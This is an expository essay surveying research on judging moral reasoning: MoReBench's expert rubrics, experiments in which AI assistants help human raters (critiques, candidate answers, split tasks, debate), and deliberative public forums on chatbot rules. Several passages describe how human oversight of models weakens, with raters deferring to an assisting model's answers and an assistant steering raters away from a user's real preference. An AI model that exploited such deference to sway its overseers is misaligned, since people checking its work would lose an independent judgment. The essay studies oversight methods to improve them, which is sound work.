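A list of ten principles is too coarse to capture good moral reasoning about a particular case. The benchmark *MoReBench* (2025) uses more detailed standards written by 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of whom have doctorates. For each of 1,000 scenarios, one expert wrote a *rubric* of at least 20 criteria that good reasoning about the case should meet, and a second expert reviewed it. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total. For example, a criterion might require the answer to mention a particular person's interests or explain how two considerations bear on each other.

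Each criterion has a weight from −3 (seriously harmful) to 3 (essential). An answer scores 100 if it meets every positively weighted criterion and no negatively weighted one. A language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Two human experts who made these decisions independently had a kappa of 0.75, so people can apply the criteria fairly consistently once they are written.

MoReBench scores reasoning instead of verdicts because moral dilemmas often have more than one defensible answer. It tested whether its rubrics work as intended on 30 scenarios. Experts wrote reasoning of deliberately low, medium and high quality, and the three levels received significantly different scores. Other experts then wrote high-quality reasoning for the opposite conclusions, which scored 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.53 for the original high-quality reasoning. The difference was not significant,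 so the rubrics did not favour one conclusion, at least in these cases. Even philosophers trying to reason well in about 500 words fell far short of full marks.

Language models fell short as well. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench underestimates them because the philosophers listed everything that matters in a case, while the models wrote a single analysis, in which nobody would include every relevant point. They therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the scenarios. MoReBench's judge, itself a language model, then decided whether each of the philosophers' criteria had a counterpart in the model's rubric.

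| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's rubric (%) | Score for the model's open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The rubrics written by the first three models captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' open answers scored 68 to 72. This is good evidence that the models can identify more moral considerations than they include in a single answer. It also suggests that a rubric of 20 or more points is a demanding standard for any one piece of writing.

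The last four models in the table are small and older, and they make the result harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. On average, the larger models scored about 15 points higher than the small ones on their open answers but only about 3 points higher on their rubrics. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the moral knowledge that the task requires. That may be correct, since training data includes a great deal of writing about ethics, and the small models may lack only the ability to organise what they learned from it.

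But a test on which nearly everyone scores well may be easy. The comparison doesn't penalize long lists, and a list that mentions autonomy, safety, honesty, other people's interests and possible alternatives will match something in almost any philosopher's rubric. Researchers could check for this by giving the judge a rubric that a model wrote for a different case. If that rubric captured 75% of the philosophers' points, a score of 85% would be weak evidence that the model had understood the case it was given. It would also help to know how much of one philosopher's rubric a second philosopher would capture when working independently. MoReBench doesn't measure this, because the second expert revised the first one's list.

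Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that appeared on only one side. Across 100 cases and 11 models, 5,748 points were listed only by a model and 2,542 only by the philosophers. The models' additions were mostly about how to reason and advise, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, presenting both sides fairly and suggesting practical steps. The philosophers more often added consequences specific to the case, such as damage to someone's career. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some people would not count advice about reasoning as a moral consideration. GPT-5.4 was one of the 11 models and also helped decide which points were unique, which could have biased the counts. Its own rubrics had the highest ratio, with 4.4 unique points for each one that only the philosophers had listed. A second method, based on similarity of wording, had to agree with each decision, which limits the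 possible bias but may not remove it.

Finally, Zhu and Lazar examined the philosophers' criteria. Some required an answer to make several points at once or to make a point in a particular way. Under MoReBench's instructions, the philosophers were supposed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but Zhu and Lazar judged that 44% of the criteria did not follow this rule. GPT-5.4 proposed more general versions and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and the gap between the best and the worst narrowed from 11.7 points to 7.6.

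Some of the original criteria were probably too narrow. An answer that protects the father's wishes in another way should not lose marks for leaving out a particular legal document that a philosopher asked for. But an extra requirement can also separate good reasoning from a list of topics. "Mentions the father's autonomy" is easier to satisfy than "explains why his refusal should count even though his memory is failing". With the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Two language models had also revised the criteria used to score language models, so the new rubrics are no longer an independent expert measurement.

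The MoReBench team's own test could help show how much the revision lost. Experts have already written low-, medium- and high-quality reasoning for 30 scenarios, and a researcher could score it with the rewritten criteria. If the three levels still received clearly different scores, the revision would have removed unfair requirements and kept the useful ones. If the scores were nearly equal, the rubrics would no longer distinguish good reasoning from bad, and the small models' high scores would mean little. The same test would work for rubric writing if philosophers with different levels of experience each wrote a list of criteria for the same cases.

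### Limits of one-off comparisons

A single comparison of two groups makes it easy to confuse differences in competence with differences in standards. When lay assessors see no difference between philosophers' answers and lay people's, for instance, philosophers might still see one. A fuller version of Kilov and colleagues' experiment would have both groups assess both sets of answers. If each group preferred its own members' reasoning, the groups would probably be applying different standards. If both preferred the philosophers' answers when given time to read them carefully, that would be much better evidence of expertise.

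Most of these studies also recorded each person's judgment of a case only once, so nobody can tell whether the crowdworkers disagreed with the experts because they held a different, stable view or because they clicked carelessly.

A single rating also records what someone thinks before hearing any objection. The crowdworker who gave full marks for asking whether the distressed person had anyone to reach out to may not have considered that the question left that person to find help alone. A researcher could show the crowdworker the experts' explanation and ask for a new rating. If the crowdworker lowered it, they had probably overlooked something at first, and if not, they may place more value on encouraging people to turn to their friends.

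## Experiments with raters who are helped by an AI

An AI can supply that kind of explanation for every case, at little cost and before the rater has decided anything. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes such help as a way to amplify human raters, who see more but still make the decision. It also warns that raters might always defer to an assistant that gives an answer with a persuasive explanation, in which case having a person in the process would achieve nothing.

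### Forms of help

Researchers have tried several forms of help. For the two replies to the daughter, they might look like this:

- A critique points out faults. The assistant might note that Reply B never mentions what the father could do if he hated the care home.
- Candidate answers give the rater the assistant's most likely verdicts, with a short reason for each.
- A split task breaks the question into parts, such as whether the reply describes the risk of falls correctly. The assistant fills in the parts it is sure of and leaves the rest to the rater.
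- In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite verdicts, and the rater decides between them.

All of these rely on *complementarity*: people and models make different mistakes, so a good combination could do better than either alone. That has been hard to achieve with critiques. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which CriticGPT, a model built to find bugs, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

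### When the assisting model is right and when it is wrong

Shi and colleagues ran the largest test on safety-related tasks, collecting 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The items included spotting deception by an AI, deciding whether a household robot should refuse a task, and answering questions about different cultures. Without help, committees of three were nearly as accurate as the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right on 65.3% of items. On 12.7% of items the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong, and on 15.5% the reverse was true. Always choosing the correct answer when the two differed in this way would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

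People also gave a more independent second opinion than another model did. The committees' errors correlated at 0.41 with a model's, while Sonnet's correlated at 0.60 with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Although the committees were less accurate overall than either model, they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

Much of that independence disappeared when the raters had help. One set of raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence. Another set worked on tasks that Gemini had split into parts. With both kinds of help, overall accuracy barely changed, but the committees' accuracy fell by about 15 points on items that the assisting model got wrong by itself. On items that the models got right, it rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points. These changes imply that the correlation between the committees' errors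 and the model's rose from about 0.4 to about 0.6 with candidate answers and almost 0.7 with split tasks. The errors of a committee with help were therefore about as similar to its assistant's as a second model's would have been.

The candidate answers often included the right one, but raters rarely chose it. On the deception items, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of the responses that chose a listed candidate picked the right one. When tasks were split into parts, raters had little left to do. On the culture questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so most raters only reviewed its work.

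The comparisons are only observational because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not establish that they assigned raters at random. Each form of help also used only one model, so the effect of the help cannot be separated from the effect of the model. Still, less able raters would probably have done worse whether the model was right or wrong. Instead, raters did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as they would if they deferred to it.

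*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with similar methods, found less harm. People got help on the items where a weaker model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident. Showing them its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's suggestion was right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong. People mostly adopted good suggestions and did not become much better at catching bad ones.

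Splitting tasks raised accuracy in that study by 10 to 25 points on looking up facts, reading long texts and some expert-level questions, but did not improve it on three sets of deception items. Xu and colleagues suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Splitting a value question carries a similar risk. An assistant could split the daughter's question into the chance of a fall, the cost of nursing and the reasons for her father's refusal, but leave out how much each should count, which is what she needs help with.

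### Evidence without a verdict

Raters may defer less if the assistant shows them its evidence but not its conclusion. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's replies, which raters marked as accurate or inaccurate. A fact-checking model searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unaided raters.

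For these harder sentences, the researchers divided the raters into ten groups. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different selection of the model's output. Only the raters who saw search results and quotations, but not the model's reasoning or verdict, did significantly better than those who worked alone (73.3% against 69.3%). Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model's verdict was right. Where it was wrong, they did no worse than the unaided group (64.0% against 61.5%).

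Raters who saw both the model's reasoning and its verdict did best when the model was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. For another group, the model argued for both verdicts. This neither helped nor harmed the raters, and Jain and colleagues think they may have ignored it.

The benefit also depended on the raters' skill. In a later round with the same pool, unaided raters improved to 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences, and evidence no longer helped. The fullest form of help, which included the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the harder sentences. The results of testing an assistant can therefore stop holding as raters gain practice.

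For the daughter's question, an assistant could give raters research on falls and on how people with dementia adjust to care homes without saying which reply is better. That would remove the most obvious cue for raters to defer to the assistant. Its choice of evidence can still steer them, as a briefing can steer a panel, and that choice is harder to check than a quotation about a fact.

### Experts who scored before they saw the AI's scores

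Raters can also record their own scores before they see any help. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts first scored 12 teaching videos alone, from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including factual accuracy and whether the pace suited the intended learner. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores.

The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors. On the 26 planted errors that the researchers could verify from the videos, the experts' average agreement was 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for AI scores close to the reference. The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of those close to the reference.

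Few of the experts were misled, however. They changed their own score in 21% of the cases with a planted error, and only about one in six of those changes moved towards the false score, or about 11 of 312 ratings. Committing to a score first may have protected them, although experts may also defer less than the online raters in the other studies.

The AI's unaltered comments seem to have helped. On the scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. In one video about cell division, the AI flagged that the narrator had placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase, a mistake all 12 experts had missed.

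The size of the improvement is uncertain because one researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. The improvement shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when the references are built only from the experts' first scores. No group scored the videos twice without the AI, so part of the improvement could come from practice.

The experts agreed more with one another after seeing the AI's scores. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for scales and for many raters, rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues regard this as independent evidence that the AI helped, since agreement among the experts does not depend on the reference scores. But people who read the same comments tend to converge whether or not the comments are right.

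The AI had biases that the experts could have adopted. When it ran on Gemini, it scored the visual qualities of the videos 0.67 points too high on average, compared with 0.06 when it ran on a GPT model. But both versions rated factual accuracy too high, by 0.83 points with Gemini and 0.66 with GPT.

### Debates between two models

Proponents of AI debate hope that a false claim will be easier to expose than to defend. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. In both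 kinds of session, participants could ask questions, and they gave a verdict before and after the session.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The advantage of debate was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points for sceptics.

Average accuracy with the single adviser stayed flat, but results differed greatly depending on which side the adviser argued. The published breakdown implies that participants started out right in about 61% of sessions either way, and ended up right in about 84% of those where the adviser argued for the truth and about 37% of those where it argued for a falsehood. Among people who were right at first and heard the adviser argue against their answer, only 49.3% kept it.

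How bad this is depends on how often a real adviser is wrong. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right more often, their accuracy would match the 70.1% reached with debate once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. Simply accepting the adviser's answer would then work equally well. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows how reliable the model is, as is usual with value questions.

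Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human judges with language models. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft policy and "mirror life", and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while with a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Weighted votes among several people were the most accurate, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

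These results support debate, though less strongly than the title suggests. The people who read debates began below the 50% that guessing would give, so they had more room to improve than those with an adviser. The percentages fit groups of about 90 and 80 people, small enough that chance could explain the difference between their final scores. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related claim instead of the one debated, the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not significant either.

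The effect of debate on model judges varied. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the second change was not quite significant. These models began with far more knowledge of the topics than the people did, so they had less to gain. In Rahman and colleagues' study, model judges instructed to act as people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, more often than the human participants, but that figure alone doesn't show that debate improved their accuracy.

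According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier trials, debate has worked best when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, judges who heard a debate have not consistently done better than judges who answered directly. Models debating the father's move might bring up research that the rater doesn't know. But once they agree on his risk of falling, neither can quote a passage that settles whether his old convictions or his present wishes should count for more.

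### The value items and their answer key

Every result so far depends on some kind of answer key. For most tasks, the key records something people can check, such as whether a source supports a sentence. Shi and colleagues' suite also includes Attune, a set of 800 items that they classify under alignment and values, where "accuracy" has a different meaning.

The items come from *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026). Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with language models on assigned topics such as money, politics and friends. At each turn, they compared three replies: the model's original, a second that the model wrote after learning what they wanted, and one they had drafted themselves. Each Attune item shows a new rater two replies, and the rater's choice counts as correct if it matches the preference of the person in the conversation.

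Attune's answer key is the verdict of an affected user, one of the four substitutes for ground truth. When a committee scores badly, one substitute has disagreed with another, and we don't know whether the committee's choice was worse. The user may also have liked a reply partly because it was her own draft.

The new raters did not see the earlier conversation, which makes the scores even harder to interpret. On the half of the items that Shi and colleagues held out for testing, committees matched the participant 46.1% of the time unaided, 50.2% with candidate answers and 44.7% with split tasks. Sonnet matched 53.4% and Gemini 48.8%. All of these are close to the 50% expected from guessing between two replies. In Lubrano and colleagues' own test, where models saw the conversation up to that point, the best of 11 models predicted preferences correctly 64.6% of the time.

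An AI assistant that knows only part of a person's situation can talk raters out of a choice that suits that person. In one item, a participant asked whether music could also have bad effects on hormones. Two replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether these resembled what the participant had seen in a film. The participant preferred that reply, and so did all three unaided raters. Sonnet recommended the other reply because the film seemed out of place, and all three raters who saw its reasons chose that one too. The participant had probably mentioned the film earlier.

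On another item, Gemini split the comparison of two replies into smaller questions. It had already answered which reply validated the user's worry more fully and which was better overall. All three aided raters adopted its choice, and they took longer than the unaided raters, who had all sided with the participant. The extra time may not reflect deliberation, since Shi and colleagues point out that each step only restated the model's preference.

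Jain and colleagues remark that people are by definition more accurate than an AI about human preferences. That is plausible when people report their own preferences, but a stranger who ranks replies to the daughter is not reporting the daughter's preferences. It is also unclear how to measure an assistant's effect on value judgments. In fact-checking, a rater who moves from a correct verdict to an incorrect one has been misled. On a value question, a rater who changes her mind after reading the assistant's critique may have deferred to it or learned something from it, and the data would look the same either way.

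### What agreement with an assistant is worth

The studies with an answer key allow a rough estimate of how much a rater's agreement with a model should count. Agreement is evidence for the model's answer only to the extent that raters agree with it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Unaided committees were right about 76% of the time when Sonnet was right, and wrong about 63% of the time when it was wrong. If each question had only two possible answers, a committee that was wrong when Sonnet was wrong would have given the same answer, so agreement would favour Sonnet's answer by 76 to 63, or 1.21 to 1. For committees shown candidate answers, the figures are 84% and 79%, and the ratio drops to 1.05 to 1.

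The table gives the same calculation for the other studies that report the necessary figures.

| Help | Raters right when the model is right (%) | Raters right when the model is wrong (%) | How far agreement favours the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | 76 → 84 | 37 → 21 | 1.21 → 1.05 |
| Split task (Shi and colleagues) | 78 → 89 | 36 → 22 | 1.22 → 1.14 |
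| Single adviser (Rahman and colleagues) | 62 → 84 | 61 → 37 | 1.58 → 1.34 |
| Evidence only (Jain and colleagues) | 71 → 79 | 62 → 64 | 1.85 → 2.20 |

The rows use different tasks and kinds of rater, so comparisons are meaningful mainly within each row. Some questions in Shi and colleagues' data had more than two possible answers, so the true ratios for that study are higher than those shown. Even so, every form of help that included the model's conclusions made agreement less informative, and evidence alone may have done so too. If a model is right 65% of the time, agreement from an unaided committee raises the probability that its answer is correct to about 69%, while agreement from a committee that has seen the model's candidate answers raises it to only about 66%.

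No one can calculate this ratio for the daughter's two replies, because that requires knowing when the model is right. A researcher can still measure deference by assigning the assistant's recommendation at random. Rahman and colleagues did this with a single adviser, and the share of participants who agreed with its side rose from about 50% before its advice to about 73% afterwards. For the two replies, half of the raters could see an assistant recommend Reply A and half could see it recommend Reply B, with equally careful arguments. If each half mostly follows its assistant, their agreement is very weak evidence that the recommendation is right. If both halves favour the same reply, the assistant's recommendation cannot be the reason.

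Agreement is more informative when raters give a first rating before seeing the assistant's opinion, because the assistant cannot have influenced that rating. Researchers could treat these first ratings as the independent measurement, collect revised ratings separately, and ask raters why they changed their ratings. Others can check a reason like "The reply gets the phase of cell division wrong", whereas "The other reply seemed more complete" could just restate the assistant's opinion.

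Using an assistant from a different model family should also help, particularly when the replies come from a model that might share the assistant's blind spots. The gain is probably smaller than from blind ratings. Sonnet and Gemini come from different companies, but their errors correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and people who had worked without help. Machidon and colleagues found that frontier models also tend to give the same reasons for their moral verdicts.

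## Experiments in which lay people deliberate before judging

Members of a deliberating panel get help from written briefings, experts and one another, whereas a rater with an AI assistant gets help from one source and then decides alone. The panel's organisers expect some members to change their minds. The panel's verdict can serve as a check on the experts' verdict only if the experts did not cause those changes.

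### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, describe how it works:

1. Organisers draw a random, representative sample of the public and ask each person to rate a set of policy proposals.
2. They hand out briefing materials that give arguments on both sides, which outside advisers have vetted for balance.
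3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups and write questions for the experts.
4. Experts who disagree with one another answer the questions.
5. Participants rate the same proposals again.

Some polls add a control group that fills in both questionnaires but doesn't attend the event. Citizens' assemblies use similar methods but usually meet for longer and end with joint recommendations.

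A small random sample can easily be lopsided, so organisers often set quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and region. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) drew many panels by computer from 1,151 people surveyed in the UK to test how much quotas help make panels representative on characteristics the quotas leave out. Panels with demographic quotas matched the whole group's level of concern about climate change no better than simple random draws did, even when the quotas also covered party support. Only a quota on climate concern itself helped much. Similarly, a panel on the father's move could match the country's mix of ages and regions but include hardly anyone who has cared for a parent.

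Fishkin argues that deliberative polling shows what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider an issue. Ordinary polls often record the first reactions of people who know little about the subject, whereas participants in a deliberative poll meet people who disagree with them and usually know more by the end. Hewitt and colleagues add that people who disagree about a policy can still agree that this kind of deliberation is a fair way to change minds.

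Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the result of deliberation describes a hypothetical public, and that participants choose only among options somebody else has written. There may be several such publics, because a different set of briefings would also count as "information". The fairness of the process is a reason to accept its result as legitimate, but it is not evidence that the result is right.

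### Forums on how chatbots should behave

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held a deliberative poll on chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports that 1,545 people spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals and another 1,108 served as controls. Software ran the video discussions, managing the queue of speakers and prompting people who had said little.

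One proposal would let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. American participants' average rating of it fell by 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 10, but only 0.60 more than the control group's did, so more than a third of the drop also occurred among people who had not deliberated. The table shows changes beyond the control group's for four proposals, with an asterisk where the change was statistically significant.

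| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 0.57* | 0.33 | 0.99* | 0.51* |
| Present international organisations' views even where they conflict with local ones | −0.55* | −0.09 | 0.49* | −0.25 |
| Let people use a chatbot's help in a relationship without telling the other person | −0.73* | 0.45* | 0.27 | −0.27 |

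Of the 36 ratings the researchers compared in this way, seven changed significantly in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. With that many tests, chance alone would produce about two significant changes per country. Deliberation had a clear effect in Spain, but the American participants' average views hardly changed on most proposals. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions matter too, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments.

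The control groups were not a perfect comparison. YouGov, a polling company, first interviewed about 16,300 people, and only 9.4% of them took part in the deliberations. Of those invited, 39% attended, whereas 74% of the controls completed the second survey. Participants and controls sometimes differed before the event. In Germany, participants rated the use of people's online activity to personalise chatbots at 4.04, compared with 4.98 among controls. Subtracting the controls' change removes a constant difference like this, but people who choose to spend a weekend discussing AI may already have been changing their minds faster.

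Stanford has since repeated the exercise several times:

- Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with 1,033 controls.
- In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated on the rules in Colorado's law on automated decisions, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.
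- In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Six companies took part, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if users could approve an action before it was final.

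Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants in both countries wanted agents to adapt to users' cultures by asking them rather than guessing from their location or language. Such conclusions help a company write general rules, but they do not rank particular replies. A panel that supports user control in general could still split over whether the daughter should overrule her father.

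### Comparing the public's rules with a company's

Other exercises collected rules or rankings from the public without briefings or face-to-face discussion. For example, the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a June 2023 exercise in which 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted statements about what would make AI safe, and OpenAI agreed in advance to respond to the results.

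Later that year, Anthropic and the same organisation trained a language model on rules from the public. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who had some familiarity with generative AI. On a website, participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could then add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, irrelevant statements and nonsense, which left 275 statements.

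The researchers chose among the statements by sorting participants into groups based on how they voted, then multiplying the groups' rates of agreement with each statement. There were two groups, so a statement supported by 95% of one and 50% of the other would score 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The cut-off was about 0.723, roughly the score of a statement with 85% support in both groups. The formula stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also removes rules on which people are deeply divided. A rule about whether an old promise should outweigh a present risk would probably fall below the cut-off.

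The researchers then trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's own. The models did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the public's model showed less bias on BBQ, the stereotype benchmark that Desai and colleagues also examined. Agreement between the two sets of rules would be weak evidence that both are right, because Anthropic's rules influenced the public's. Principles on Anthropic's list directly inspired seven of the 21 example statements the researchers posted at the start, and the researchers kept only 95 ideas, the same number as on that list. Huang and colleagues think the examples made little difference because they soon became a small share of the statements.

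In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible replies to prompts on sensitive subjects. A language model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the main disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

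If the 80% refers to pairs of replies that both sides put in the same order, guessing would give 50%, and kappa would be (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. It would also help to know how often two participants agreed with each other, since a model is unlikely to agree with them much more often than that. A more serious problem, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that the Model Spec is open to interpretation and developers had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have interpreted the document in ways people like. In that case, some of the 80% reflects the model's training on human preferences rather than agreement between people and the company's rules.

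The company adopted some of the changes that the rankings suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also noted that participants had judged single conversations without considering how a rule might work across millions of users, and that larger changes would need more deliberation and expert advice. Deliberation might show which gaps between participants' views and the company's rules come from first reactions. If people still rejected a rule after hearing why the company had adopted it, the company could not attribute their disagreement to a lack of information.

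### AI mediators and agents that speak for people

Deliberation is expensive, and organisers struggle to summarise what hundreds of people have said. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed the summarising problem with the "Habermas Machine", which uses members' written opinions and their criticisms of earlier drafts to write statements a group might jointly endorse. Anthis, Burke and colleagues report in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) that participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Revel and Pénigaud explain that such systems also use a model to predict how each person would rate the drafts, and choose among the drafts using those predictions.

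In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on a policy question with an AI's guidance before their group discussed it. Their opinions shifted by 0.73 points on average over the whole experiment, compared with 0.76 for people who used a static version and 0.79 for a control group. The direction of change was also similar, which suggests that the AI did not steer people systematically. The researchers warn that a shift in opinion could reflect either better thinking or undue influence, and that the size of the shift doesn't distinguish between them.

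Anthis and colleagues tested letting AI agents deliberate in people's place. In their main experiment, 746 Americans each used three processes to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, the person discussed the budget with four AI agents playing invented people. In another, an agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them in such a discussion. In the third, a single model interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1, respectively.

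On the study's main measure, the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. When people compared the processes directly, the agents closed about 58% of the gap (0.33 of 0.57 standard deviations). These figures measure how people felt about the process, not the quality of the resulting budget. Even in the direct discussions, no participant talked to another person.

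In an earlier experiment with 5,947 discussions among agents acting for invented people, an agent moved the final budget closer to its person's wishes if its instructions told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. If real people used such agents, those who knew how to instruct them would therefore have more influence than those who didn't. Agents that spoke later also had more influence.

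Simulated panels may also agree too easily. When Anthis and colleagues first asked agents to write open-ended policies, the agents reached agreement at the earliest possible point in every discussion, so the researchers switched to budgets to create real conflict. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated people with the real panel in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The 498 agents, created from the records of the panel's first survey, debated in groups of six. After debating, the agents' views were not consistently closer to the real panel's than when the agents never heard one another.

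Whether the outcome still counts as lay judgment depends on what the participants did. With an AI mediator, they supply the opinions, criticise the drafts and can reject the result, so the final statement is theirs in the sense that they endorse it. But they may accept a fluent compromise that none of them would have suggested, much as the raters in Shi and colleagues' study accepted the model's answers. Researchers could check for this by having each person record a verdict on the question before seeing any draft. Revel and Pénigaud recommend using such statements to help a group understand itself rather than as binding decisions.

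When an AI agent deliberates on someone's behalf, the person gives an interview but the model answers the objections, so the person misses the part of deliberation that was supposed to improve their judgment. Participants in Anthis and colleagues' study still changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent had spoken for them, compared with 15.4 when they took part directly, but the agents produced the resulting policy. A panel of such agents is closer to a set of language-model judges than to a group of lay people. Its agreement with AI-assisted raters would add little convergent evidence because both may reflect the same model's tendencies. Anthis and colleagues propose the method as a way to amplify human input, not replace it.

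### Briefings that experts write or vet

Human panels have a related problem. Many of the experts who answered questions at the 2023 forum were also advisers who had vetted its briefings, and some of those who vetted the 2025 materials also sat on the expert panels. This makes sense for accuracy, but it means the same people shaped both of the participants' main sources of outside information.

Participants did absorb the material. In the 2023 forum, the share who could say what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", which the briefing explained, rose by between 15.6 and 20.5 percentage points in Germany, Spain and the United States. Learning facts this way is welcome, but a briefing on the father's move would also influence which considerations participants thought mattered, for example by giving four pages to falls and one paragraph to his attachment to his house. If the panel then agreed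 with the geriatricians who had checked the briefing, some of that agreement would have come from the briefing itself.

The four national panels of 2023 provide a partial test of how briefing materials affect opinion, since they considered the same proposals and one committee vetted the materials. Brazilians moved against the proposal that chatbots should present international organisations' views over local ones, while Spaniards moved towards it, so the briefing did not determine the direction of change. All four panels moved the same way on the use of past conversations. This could be because the arguments for consent are good, or because the briefing made them seem stronger than they are.

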